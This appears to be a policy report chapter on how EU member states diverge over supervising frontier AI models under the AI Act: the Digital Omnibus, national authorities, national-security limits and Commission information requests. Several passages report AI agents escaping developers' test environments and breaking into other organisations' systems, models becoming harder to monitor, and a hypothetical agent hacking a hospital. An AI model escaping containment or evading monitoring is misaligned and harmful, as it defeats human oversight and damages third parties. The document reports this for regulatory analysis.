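The law is a poor measure of how far member states agree on frontier models, because the AI Act is a regulation and has imposed the same duties on model developers in all 27 states since August 2025, however much ministers disagree about them. The law varies more where the Act leaves choices to the states, for example on penalties for AI systems. France complained in February 2026 that the Act's article on fines omits some duties, which left states unsure whether they could fine companies for breaching them. States' positions and administrative practice vary much more than the law, and the evidence on positions comes mainly from the Digital Omnibus on AI.

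### The course of the Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, mainly to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems. Those duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, so every government had a reason to hurry. When the member states' ambassadors discussed the proposal on 25 February, delegations made clear that they wanted a quick agreement, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

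The ambassadors agreed the Council's mandate on 13 March, and Parliament confirmed its own on 25 March. The talks broke down on 28 April, and heise online's *Blockade in Brussels* reported that no date had been set for resuming them. The negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May, according to Reuters (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have applied.

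The Omnibus left the AI Office's role in supervising models as it was but reopened Article 75, which covers AI systems that come from the same company as the model inside them, typically a chatbot that runs on its developer's own model. The February 2026 draft made the AI Office "exclusively competent" to supervise the providers of such systems, so national authorities could no longer act against them. The draft also covered systems whose model comes from another company in the same corporate group, and AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines.

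The draft gave the AI Office strong powers to demand information, inspect business premises without notice, make a company's commitments binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. By April the presidency had simplified the text. It wrote in its note that the Office now "steps into the shoes" of a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products already on the market.

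Governments' positions on Article 75 indirectly indicate their views on frontier models. Most of the companies it affects are large model developers, so a government that trusts the AI Office to supervise a developer's chatbot probably also trusts it to supervise the underlying model. The reverse is less certain, because a government may want the AI Office to supervise the model but its own authority to supervise how the police use it.

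### What 21 governments wrote about the AI Office

The table sorts the 21 delegations whose written comments appear in the Council of the EU's *(Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026) by their view of the AI Office's role under Article 75. "Support" means a delegation accepted the role without asking to exclude any group of systems, users or data. "Opposition" means it rejected exclusive or further central supervision in general, even if it also proposed fallback wording. "Silence" means it took no position on the role itself, even if it commented on details.

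| Delegation | Code | What it wrote on Article 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | Support | Welcomed the involvement of national authorities; wanted them to be able to raise concerns unasked |
| Spain | Support | Had no objection to the main paragraph; wanted the Office to share its findings |
| Sweden | Support | Backed several clauses; wanted authorities to be able to refuse requests that would overburden them |
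| Germany | Support with exceptions | Wanted the Office to oversee systems from providers of systemic-risk models, but not those in the financial sector |
| Netherlands | Support with exceptions | Wanted to keep organisations that use AI, and areas such as policing and courts, under national supervision |
| Poland | Support with exceptions | Saw technical advantages; wanted limits on access to public institutions' data |
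| Austria | Opposition | Declared "strong opposition" to overriding national supervision |
| Estonia | Opposition | Called exclusive competence legally questionable; wanted to limit it to cross-border cases |
| Ireland | Opposition | Urged caution about further centralisation |
| Czechia | Silence | Asked what "undertaking" means and whether the Office could inspect private homes |
| Finland | Silence | Was studying the concerns of the Netherlands |
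| France | Silence | Reserved its position on all the articles concerned |
| Italy | Silence | Understood the rationale; had concerns about inspections and sanctions |
| Malta | Silence | Wanted the Office to justify its requests to national authorities |
| Portugal | Silence | Asked how the Office and national authorities would coordinate after incidents |
| Belgium, Denmark, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Slovenia | Silence | No comment on this article |

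Three delegations supported the article, three supported it with exceptions, three opposed it and twelve took no position. Of those twelve, six commented on details or reserved their position, and six wrote nothing about the article.

Some of these positions could reasonably be coded differently. Slovakia welcomed the limits on the AI Office more clearly than the Office's role. Austria, Estonia and Ireland proposed wording that would have left the Office some exclusive powers, so they would fall under "support with exceptions" if coded on proposed wording alone. Under any reasonable coding, though, most delegations had no settled position in late February, and the rest were divided.

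National comments do not always represent a government's considered view. Ireland's comments include a sentence on what ComReg, its communications regulator, "understands" the draft to mean, so at least some of the text seems to come directly from the agency.

#### Why some governments objected

The strongest objections concern police forces and courts. Austria pointed out that a law enforcement body could build a general-purpose model and a system on top of it for its own use. The AI Office would then supervise that body as the provider of both. Austria argued that only an independent national authority should have such insight into the police, and that the AI Office, as part of the Commission, is not politically independent. The Netherlands similarly worried about AI Office inspectors entering the premises of national authorities or courts that only use such a system.

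The Netherlands also saw a possible gap in enforcement, because a national authority that suspected a breach could do nothing if the AI Office decided not to pursue the case. Parliament shared this concern and wanted national authorities to be able to step in when the Office took no action. The Council's mandate had kept the Office's exclusive competence, and in April the presidency described this as the only difference between the Council and Parliament on the article.

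Germany objected that similar systems would be treated unfairly. Under Article 75, the supervisor depends on who built the model, not on how risky the system is. For example, if two companies sell software that rates borrowers, the February draft would have the AI Office supervise the software of the company that built its own model, and a national authority supervise the software of the company that licensed one.

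Several governments also expected the AI Office's remit to grow, but for opposite reasons. The Netherlands thought building general-purpose models would become easier, so many more organisations would make both a model and a system. Poland thought the market would concentrate further, so a few companies under the Office's supervision would supply most systems. Both forecasts imply that national authorities would lose work.

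#### What the objections leave out

None of these objections concerns the AI Office's role over the models themselves. Germany was the most supportive of oversight by the Office, calling it important that the Office oversee the AI systems of companies whose models carry systemic risk, except for systems in regulated products. This is the clearest written evidence of what Germany wants from the Office on frontier AI. Poland said the article's aim was effective Commission oversight of model providers, and it wanted to stop companies from escaping that oversight by setting up separate legal entities.

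This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the Omnibus did not propose taking model supervision away from the AI Office. A government that disliked the arrangement had little to gain from criticising it in comments on another subject.

Some governments that wanted a smaller remit for the Office also wanted it to have strong enforcement powers. The Netherlands proposed writing the Commission's fines for AI systems into the Act, up to 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, to match the limits for national authorities. It argued that a matter this important should be settled in the Act rather than in a later implementing act, and Estonia argued the same about the Office's investigative powers. Germany asked for the opposite, questioning whether the Act needed so much procedural detail.

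#### What the six absent governments could change

The table omits Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Lithuania, Luxembourg and Romania. If all six supported the AI Office's role, supporters without reservations would outnumber opponents by nine to three. If all six opposed it, the ratio would be reversed. Either side could therefore have been larger among the 27, but there was no consensus.

The absent states could also have mattered in a vote. Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Austria, Ireland and Estonia either wanted exceptions or opposed the text. In rounded figures, their populations in millions are:

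83.5 + 36.5 + 18.0 + 9.2 + 5.4 + 1.4 = 154.0

154.0 ÷ 452.2 ≈ 34.1%

These six governments were about 4 million people short of a blocking minority. Romania or Bulgaria alone could have made up the difference, as could France if it had turned its reservation into a no. The three outright opponents could not have blocked anything even with all six absent states, because together they would have had only nine countries and about 11% of the population. The presidency therefore had a good reason to offer exceptions, above all to Germany.

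Silence in this round also did not mean that a government had no views on the Omnibus. On the timetable for high-risk systems, Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* lists Bulgaria with Germany, Denmark and Finland as favouring the original dates. (Germany's written comments of February instead ask for a fixed extension of 12 months, so either its position or the meaning of "original" shifted between the two.)

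### Which systems stayed with national authorities

The February draft already left national authorities to supervise AI in products covered by the EU's product-safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, and AI in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply.

The Council's announcement of the deal on 7 May gives further examples of areas in which national authorities remain competent:

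- law enforcement
- border management
- judicial authorities
- financial institutions

These examples match the main requests fairly closely. Austria and the Netherlands had wanted to keep the police, border control and courts outside the AI Office's authority, and Germany had asked for an exception for finance. The examples leave out two other requests. Austria wanted national authorities to enforce the Act's bans on certain practices in all cases, and the Netherlands wanted them to keep their powers over AI that decides on public benefits.

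The ambassadors agreed the Council's mandate only 15 days after the deadline for comments. Austria and Ireland are unlikely to have come to favour central supervision in that time. More probably, governments accepted a text that met their most important concerns because the August deadline was close and they cared more about the postponement than about the article. Their common position is therefore poor evidence that their preferences had become more similar.

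The exceptions change little for frontier developers. The AI Office still supervises a consumer chatbot from a company that also trained the model, unless someone sells a version for one of the excluded areas.

### The sharper conflict over industrial AI

Governments fought much harder over AI in products such as machines, medical devices and toys. Annex I of the AI Act divides the relevant product laws into two lists. A product covered by a law in Section A must meet the Act's requirements as well as that law's if it has a high-risk AI component. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products covered by Section B, and the EU is to add similar requirements to those product laws later. Parliament wanted to move every law from Section A to Section B.

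In a Council document of 15 April 2026, Germany said it shared Parliament's wish to deal with double obligations, overlapping requirements and legal uncertainty, according to *Германия срещу 10 държави*, a Bulgarian translation of a Politico report. Siemens and Bosch supported the move. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said at the Hanover trade fair that the original plans had not gone far enough.

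Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain warned in a joint document that the approach would deregulate AI instead of simplifying the rules. Two diplomats told Politico that Greece, Latvia, Portugal and Romania had backed this view at a meeting. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's negotiators, also opposed a full transfer, which he said would split the AI Act into 12 separate compliance systems.

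The presidency sided with the ten, writing in its note of 17 April that the change had no support in the Council and would largely exempt these products from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future. The claim of no support is hard to reconcile with Germany's document of two days earlier, unless Germany mainly wanted to end the overlap and did not insist on moving every law. The presidency may also have overstated the Council's unity because it was about to negotiate with Parliament.

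Governments behaved differently in the conflict over industrial AI than in the one over Article 75. On the AI Office, each objector wrote its own comments, and Finland was still studying the Dutch comments. On industrial AI, governments formed a bloc, a head of government took a public position and manufacturers lobbied openly. Ministers tend to go this far only on matters they consider worth a quarrel, so industrial AI probably mattered more to them than the exact reach of the AI Office.

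According to heise online, a sticking point when the talks failed in late April was the demand to exclude most industrial AI, which came from the centre-right group in Parliament and had Chancellor Friedrich Merz's support. The ten opponents represent only about 29% of the EU's population, so they could not have stopped a deal without a larger partner such as Poland.

The final deal gave Germany part of what it wanted. According to *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations*, it exempts industrial machinery, which product-safety law already covers, but keeps toys under the Act with a deadline of August 2028. In April, the presidency had offered something similar as the most far-reaching of its four options, using the Machinery Regulation as its example of a law that could move.

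The two camps are less fixed than the April dispute suggests. Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules* describes an appeal by ten countries, including Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Spain, to clarify how the AI Act overlaps with machinery law and to set more realistic deadlines. Spain thus joined Germany in this appeal despite opposing it on another point. A government can consistently want clearer rules for machinery and oppose removing medical devices from the Act.

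Germany's positions are also more consistent than they seem. On products and finance, it wanted to keep specialised supervisors and the rules that existed before the AI Act. For frontier models, where no such supervisor exists, it supported the AI Office. These positions suit German manufacturers and banks, so it is unclear whether principle or interest came first. Still, they show that a government can press for lighter rules on industrial AI without wanting lighter supervision of frontier models.

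### Whether the 2025 calls for delay covered frontier models

The best-documented debate among governments in 2025 about pausing the AI Act concerned the requirements for high-risk systems rather than the duties on frontier models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries divided over potential AI Act pause*, reported on 29 September that more governments favoured a delay than opposed one. Austria, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain were against, while France, Germany and Italy had not committed themselves. The duties for model developers had by then applied for almost two months.

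Earlier calls to revise or pause the AI Act were less specific. In March 2025, the parties negotiating Germany's new coalition discussed revising the Act to make it more "innovation-friendly", according to Sifted's *German startups rally behind new government's bid to water down AI Act* (2025). That aim could have covered the rules on models. In June, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause because common technical standards were missing, a gap that mainly affects high-risk systems.

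In an open letter of July 2025, more than 40 heads of European companies asked for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August as planned.

The Omnibus reopened the article that sets the Act's dates, giving governments a second chance to raise the matter. In their February comments on that article, none asked to postpone the model duties. Germany wanted a fixed 12-month extension for high-risk systems, Hungary and Italy wanted more time for regulatory sandboxes, and Austria preferred to keep the high-risk dates and delay only the fines. This suggests that governments wanted to delay the rules on AI products but not those on frontier models.

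One postponement did affect frontier developers, through their products. Generative AI systems must mark their output in a way that software can detect, so that platforms and fact-checkers can recognise synthetic images or text. The Commission proposed to give systems already on the market six more months, until February 2027. Poland called the delay a "key red line", and Austria, Belgium, Greece and Spain also opposed it. Greece argued that transparency was among the duties that affected citizens most, given the AI systems then on the market. The deal set a date around December 2026 instead.

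### Late designation of national authorities

Practice lags well behind both the law and the statements. Member states had to designate national authorities by August 2025. In early November 2026, 15 months after that deadline, Politico counted 16 states that had not finished. According to mitk.am, the Commission confirmed that Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had chosen no authority, and that ten other governments had made only provisional decisions that still needed formal adoption. That leaves 11 states that had met the requirement.

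The figure depends on what counts as a designation. Ireland's government announced eight authorities in March 2025, but the decision had no legal effect until 29 July, according to Mondaq's *Ireland Adopts Distributed Model For AI Oversight*. In September it announced five more, which needed a further legal amendment. A count based on announcements would therefore show more progress than one based on law. The Commission's distinction between final and provisional decisions is stricter and more useful, because a company can challenge an inspector who has no legal mandate.

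Ireland was one of the first six states to designate its authorities, according to Mondaq. If exactly six had done so by September 2025 and both counts use the same standard, the two measures of convergence give different answers:

| | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States with designated authorities | 6 of 27 (22%) | 11 of 27 (41%) |
| Share still missing (distance from the Act) | 78% | 59% |
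| Standard deviation (1 = designated, 0 = not) | 0.42 | 0.49 |

As member states moved closer to what the Act requires, they also became less alike. This is normal when countries adopt a rule one after another, because variation is greatest when half of them have adopted it. Low variation in the autumn of 2025 would have been a sign that they were all late.

Even the states that comply with the Act organize supervision differently. The Act requires each state to have at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that test products. Ireland has divided the work among 15 authorities and plans a central office to coordinate them.

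In comments of February 2026, six months after the deadline for designating national authorities, Germany suggested extending the deadline or having the Commission wait before opening infringement proceedings. Ireland asked other member states to consider this, although it had already designated authorities. Austria argued in the same round that independent national authorities must supervise sensitive systems, but by November it still had none under the Act. This argument may explain part of the delay, because Austria wants an authority that nobody in the police or justice system could use to interfere with others, and such a body takes longer to set up.

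#### How much the delay matters for frontier models

The delay has little direct effect on the supervision of frontier models, because the Commission can use its powers over model developers without help from any national authority. For example, the AI Office can examine a model used in Croatia even though Croatia has not named an authority.

The AI Office depends more on national authorities when it has to act inside a member state. Under the February draft, if a company obstructed an inspection of its AI system, the national authority had to help and, where appropriate, call the police. The Office could also ask that authority to investigate on its behalf. If a member state had not designated an authority, it would be unclear whom the Office should ask. This matters most in Ireland, where several of the largest American developers have their European base, and Ireland has designated its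 authorities. Sweden warned, however, that large requests from the Office could keep its authorities from their own work.

The more serious problem when a member state has no national authority is that information gets lost. National authorities supervise the many systems that other companies build on frontier models, so they are likely to hear first when one of those systems goes wrong. If a bank in Vienna finds that its customer-service software can be tricked into revealing personal data, the cause may lie in the underlying model. A national authority could recognise the pattern and ask the Commission to act against the model's developer. Without one, the complaint may go to a data protection office or a consumer body that has no routine for passing it on.

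This loss is smaller than one might expect from the number of missing authorities. The same model is in use across the EU, so a fault that appears in Vienna will probably also appear in Dublin or Madrid, and the AI Office needs only a few attentive authorities to learn of it. The exception is a fault that appears in only one language, such as a model refusing dangerous requests in English but answering them in Hungarian. Authorities in countries where that language is spoken would be best placed to notice it, but the governments of Hungary, Bulgaria, Croatia and Slovakia have yet to choose theirs.

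## National security and responses to AI incidents

Governments would not tell the AI Office everything they know about a frontier model even if every member state had named its AI authority. Intelligence services hold some of that information, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. This limits a common EU position most when a commercial product can also threaten a state, such as a model capable of serious cyberattacks.

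### What EU law leaves to the member states

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 2(3) of the AI Act leaves Member States' powers in this field unaffected. It also excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies regardless of who runs the system, so it also covers targeting software that a private contractor operates for an army.

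The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. Under Recital 24, a system sold for both national security and another purpose, such as ordinary police work, must comply with the Act. If an intelligence service lends its software to detectives investigating fraud, the Act applies to that use.

The Court of Justice has also limited governments' ability to avoid EU law by invoking national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it examined French rules that made telecoms operators keep their customers' traffic and location data for the security services. Several governments argued that Article 4(2) prevented EU privacy law from applying. The Court held that states define their own essential security interests, but that a national security aim alone does not exempt a measure from EU law.

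The Court ruled that EU privacy law covered the duties a state places on private companies, but not what security services do by themselves. A state facing a serious and genuine threat to national security could still order much broader data storage than it could to fight ordinary crime, but only for a limited time and under independent review.

That judgment interpreted a privacy directive, and the AI Act has its own, more strongly worded exclusion. Applying the same distinction to AI models is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one because the Act also regulates private companies.

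Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union separately allows a state to withhold information in its possession if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The Court interprets this article strictly. In *Commission v Finland* (2009), which concerned customs duties on military equipment, it required Finland to prove that it needed the exception.

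### A commercial model that can carry out cyberattacks

The AI Act applies to a general-purpose model that an American developer sells to European companies, even if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. The Act's national security exclusion depends on the purpose of a system, not on how dangerous the underlying model is. If it depended on danger, a model could escape supervision because it posed a serious security risk. Developers must also assess risks that include offensive cyber operations.

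If the German armed forces build a purely military system on the model, the AI Office cannot supervise that system, but it can still examine the model because the developer also sells it to others. The AI Office's role is less clear if the developer trains a version for one intelligence service and sells it to nobody else, because the exclusion mentions AI systems but not models. It would probably have no role, since the developer would hardly have placed that version on the market.

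A government might test a commercial model, find a weakness and order the developer not to tell the AI Office. Under the reasoning in *La Quadrature du Net*, the government would have to justify that order, because it would place a duty on a private company in a field that EU law regulates. The government could much more easily keep its own test report secret. The AI Office can therefore usually get information from the developer, but it depends on a government's willingness to share that government's own findings.

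### Which body handles which question

An attack by such a model would involve several authorities, each with a different task.

| Question | Main body | Who else may claim it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer assess and reduce the risk? | AI Office | A national agency that has tested the model |
| How can a hospital or power company stop the attack? | National cybersecurity agency | ENISA, if the attack affects several states |
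| Which software flaw did the attack use? | National incident response teams and ENISA | The AI Office, if a model found the flaw |
| Is a foreign state behind the attack? | National intelligence services | Police and prosecutors |

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, mainly supports the national agencies and has no power over model developers, but it receives some reports directly. From 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, requires manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws through a platform that ENISA runs. Intelligence services have no comparable duty to report to the EU, and the EU's own intelligence centre works largely with what they choose to send it.

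A single AI incident can trigger reporting duties under two EU laws. For example, an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks by itself, might escape from a developer's test and break into a hospital's network. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, would require the hospital to warn its national authority or response team within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Article 55 of the AI Act would require the developer to report a serious incident to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities.

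The hospital knows what the intruder damaged but may not know the intruder was an AI agent, while the developer may know that an agent escaped but not where it went. Somebody has to connect their two reports, and neither law clearly assigns that task to one body.

Responsibilities can be unclear even within the EU institutions. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its cybersecurity model GPT-5.5-Cyber. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier named ENISA, the AI Office and DG CONNECT as possible recipients but said the Commission had not decided between them, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

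### National evaluators and the AI Office

France has the most developed national arrangement in the EU for evaluating frontier models. In January 2025 its government announced the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA), which coordinates four existing bodies and is not a separate legal entity. The four are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat steers INESIA together with the economy ministry's enterprise department, which also represents France on the AI Board.

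This structure lets INESIA's model testers, unlike the AI Office's, work alongside people who know about current attacks, including from classified sources, because ANSSI defends French networks and belongs to the security secretariat. But INESIA has no power under the AI Act to make a developer hand over a model. The economy ministry, which is responsible for promoting French industry, also helps steer the evaluation of models, possibly including Mistral's.

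Other member states have organised the work differently. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, is mainly a supervisor under the AI Act. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security studies AI security as part of its general cybersecurity work. States without such expertise can ask the Scientific Panel for help with enforcement, and the AI Office handles those requests, according to EUR-Lex.

The AI Office's safety unit has more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to a reply to the Polish MEP Piotr Müller reported by Pisonero Hernández. Fortune (2026) wrote at the end of July that the EU was expanding the Office. Comparing the Office's staff numbers with INESIA's would be misleading because INESIA draws on people who also have other jobs.

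The Office's main advantage is its legal powers. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets out what the Commission can demand in an evaluation. Besides the source code, access may include the model weights (the trained parameters) and the servers on which the model runs. This access can match or exceed that of the developer's own employees. The Commission can also ask the developer to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators are testing. If it needs more expertise, it can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly or choose other experts through a public call.

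### Who gained access to restricted models in 2026

The AI Office could not yet use its legal powers in the first half of 2026, so they mattered little. Lawfare describes the Office's dealings with developers before 2 August as informal. Developers decided who could see restricted models, which they release only to selected users because of what the models can do.

Anthropic's Mythos was the most prominent case. The company gave access to its Project Glasswing partners and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană cere acces la Inteligenţa Artificială avansată*. The Decoder reports that, as of May, the British AI Security Institute was the only European government body that had tested the model directly. Britain is outside the EU and had no legal power to demand access, which suggests that expertise and a working relationship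 with the company mattered more than regulation at that stage.

The Commission had by then held four or five meetings with Anthropic without reaching an agreement. When a journalist asked whether it had formally requested Mythos, Regnier avoided the question. Anthropic later offered ENISA access to the model, according to Pisonero Hernández. The Next Web's report that the company agreed in June to share the model probably refers to this arrangement.

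OpenAI was more forthcoming, confirming in May that European partners would get GPT-5.5-Cyber. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs its programme for governments, wrote to the Commission and the member states about the model. In the letter, quoted by the American radio station KFGO, he promised defensive tools for "trusted actors". OpenAI therefore dealt with national governments directly as well as through the Commission, and under that wording it would decide who counted as trusted.

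The purpose of access also affects who benefits from it. ENISA would mainly use Mythos to help defend European networks, whereas the AI Office could use what it learned to supervise Anthropic. A developer therefore has a reason to prefer giving access to ENISA. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to have access to Mythos so that competition would be fair. Several American banks already had access when he said this.

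It is not publicly known whether ENISA or the Commission shared test results with the member states. Reports from these months describe offers and agreements, but not how many people could use a model, for how long, or what they could pass on. The British institute has published some of its evaluations since 2024, so EU governments may have learned more about certain models from it than from each other.

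### The Commission's information requests

The Commission first used its new powers in late August. On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received information requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, but at least some must have been sent earlier, since Borak had already reported them.

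The Commission sent out two sets of questions. One went to developers of the most advanced models and asked how they secure their models, how outside experts test them and how the companies monitor use after release. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the Commission also asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The other set, on copyright and training data, went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in the AI Office's informal talks.

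The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, told the German news agency dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

The requests to model developers rest on Article 91 of the AI Act, so a developer that ignores one risks a fine. By contrast, according to Mondaq, a company can ignore a simple request about an AI system, but it risks a fine if it answers incorrectly. The Commission asked about compliance with market rules, so it did not need to claim any power over national security, even though the answers might interest a security service.

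#### The further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Officials said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public, according to The Financial Express. The companies also voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites without independent confirmation.

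On 6 November the Office sent both companies questions about the incidents themselves. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* gives the fullest list. The Commission asked about the number of incidents, their effects in Europe, the companies' response and which models were responsible. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

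A few days later, Virkkunen explained the questions to four journalists in Lisbon. She said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she adds that developers sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. If so, stricter reporting duties alone would not solve the problem, because a company cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. The Commission would also need reports from the organisations that the agents broke into, and those reports go first to national cybersecurity authorities.

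Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the questions about the incidents to October. Virkkunen's date is more reliable because she gave it publicly within days, while Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources. Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, an article on the French technology site KultureGeek.

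Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Opening proceedings would make the Commission seem less hesitant, particularly as President Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google in July. A fine would still take time, partly because developers have at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings under the implementing act. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures sooner, based on prima facie evidence of a breach.

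#### Whether the Act covers escapes during testing

Constantin reports that some lawyers argue the Act does not cover the incidents because they happened during tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that probably does not help the Commission much, because the Act describes such testing as a deliberate way of collecting data outside a laboratory, and nobody planned for these agents to leave the laboratory.

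Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because it requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument is strongest if the escaped model was already on sale, because the exemption covers only what happens before that point. For an unreleased model, the two articles conflict, and a court may have to decide which prevails.

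Whether the exemption applies also affects how Brussels and the member states divide the work. If it applies, the AI Office has no case under these duties, and national police and cybersecurity agencies are mainly responsible for responding to such an incident. The AI Office would then lose authority over some of the most serious incidents even though no government had invoked national security.

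#### What member states were told

Very little is public about what the Commission told governments. In July, Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that the Commission had engaged with member states and many others on AI-assisted hacking. The Scientific Panel, which does not represent governments, held a special meeting on 9 October on loss-of-control incidents and whether models can still be monitored, according to the European Commission.

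The best clue to what governments were told about the incidents comes from two meetings in November. On 16 November the AI Office updated the Advisory Forum, a body of companies and civil society groups, on its enforcement work and gave it an overview of recent technology, including incidents. Two days later the AI Board, which represents member states, heard what Uuk calls a "technological stocktaking". If both bodies got the same presentation, governments heard about the incidents in general terms. Uuk's summary mentions an enforcement update for the Forum but none for the Board, though the Board may have received one in confidence.

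### Whether sensitive findings should stay national

One argument for central handling is that the same model is on sale in all 27 member states. A model that can break into a common type of server can do so in both Lisbon and Helsinki, so 27 separate evaluations would mostly repeat each other. Only the Commission can compel a developer to cooperate under the AI Act, and a small state could not afford a team like INESIA's. Each additional evaluator with access to a model's weights also gives thieves another place to steal them.

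Governments have good reasons to keep some findings to themselves. A test may show that a model can shut down a particular country's power grid, and an attacker could learn about both the grid and the model from the result. Intelligence services also share information on the condition that the recipient does not pass it on, and a service that breaks this condition may stop receiving information.

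A national agency that gives such findings to the Commission risks having them disclosed. If the Commission relies on them to fine a developer, the developer has a right to see the case file. The implementing act generally protects confidential information and national authorities' internal documents, but not where the Commission needs the information to prove a breach. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts might then read the agency's secret material. The Commission can withhold or redact documents in exceptional cases, but a cautious agency may not want to rely on that.

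The Commission's own security is another concern. When journalists asked in May how the Commission would protect a restricted model, Regnier promised the necessary precautions but gave no details.

Sharing every finding with all 27 governments would be riskier than either alternative. If each government had an independent 1% chance per year of leaking a document, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 1 − 0.99^27, or about 24%. The 1% figure is invented, and real leaks are not independent, but the risk grows with the number of recipients.

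A workable arrangement would divide findings by subject. The AI Office could hold findings about a model's abilities and tell governments how serious they are without describing the method of attack. National agencies could keep findings about their own networks. This division is hardest to apply to a newly discovered flaw in widely used software, because every state needs the fix but an intelligence service may want to exploit the flaw first. EU law does not let the AI Office force the service to reveal the flaw, but the Office could ask the model's developer about it if the developer's own tests had found it.

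## Speaking for Europe in international talks

If the AI Office finds a dangerous ability in an American model, the finding also matters in Washington, Ottawa and Tokyo. In the autumn of 2026, several European governments therefore called for international rules on frontier AI. The EU treaties divide the job of negotiating such rules, because frontier AI involves both market regulation and foreign and security policy. The Commission represents the EU abroad in most fields, including the market rules on which the AI Act is based. The president of the European Council, António Costa, and the High Representative speak on foreign and security policy.

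### What "one voice" can mean

On 1 December 2026, Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, said that the EU should speak with one voice on AI safety, Newsbomb reports. "One voice" can mean that a single person or institution speaks for all 27 governments, that everybody who speaks for Europe says much the same thing, or that the governments share one policy. Sharing a policy takes more work, because the governments must agree on what they want, what they would give up for it and what they will do if others refuse.

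The EU can have a single representative in international talks without having an agreed policy. On 24 September, European Council President António Costa addressed the UN General Assembly on behalf of the EU. According to Infobae's *El presidente del Consejo Europeo pide en la ONU que países controlen* (2026), he said that a few large companies could not be left to regulate AI and that its development needed a safe pace. Governments would still have to agree on who sets that pace, and how, before it could become policy.

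At a G7 summit, the leaders of France, Germany and Italy speak for their own countries, alongside the presidents of the Commission and the European Council. But the AI Act binds all three countries, so they already share a policy on developers' duties.

### Who sits at the table

#### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The EU came closest to having one representative, one message and one policy in the talks on the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. All 27 member states belong to the Council of Europe and could have negotiated separately, but the Commission negotiated for the EU on instructions from the Council of the EU. The convention's text was ready on 17 May 2024. SITA's *Štáty EÚ prijali prelomový Akt o umelej inteligencii* reports that the Commission briefed the EU's telecoms ministers on it four days later, at the meeting where they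 adopted the AI Act.

When the convention opened for signature in September 2024, the EU signed it alongside the United States, the United Kingdom and others, but no member state signed separately that day. This was mainly because, once the EU has common rules on a subject, only the EU may conclude a treaty that could affect those rules, and the AI Act overlaps with much of the convention.

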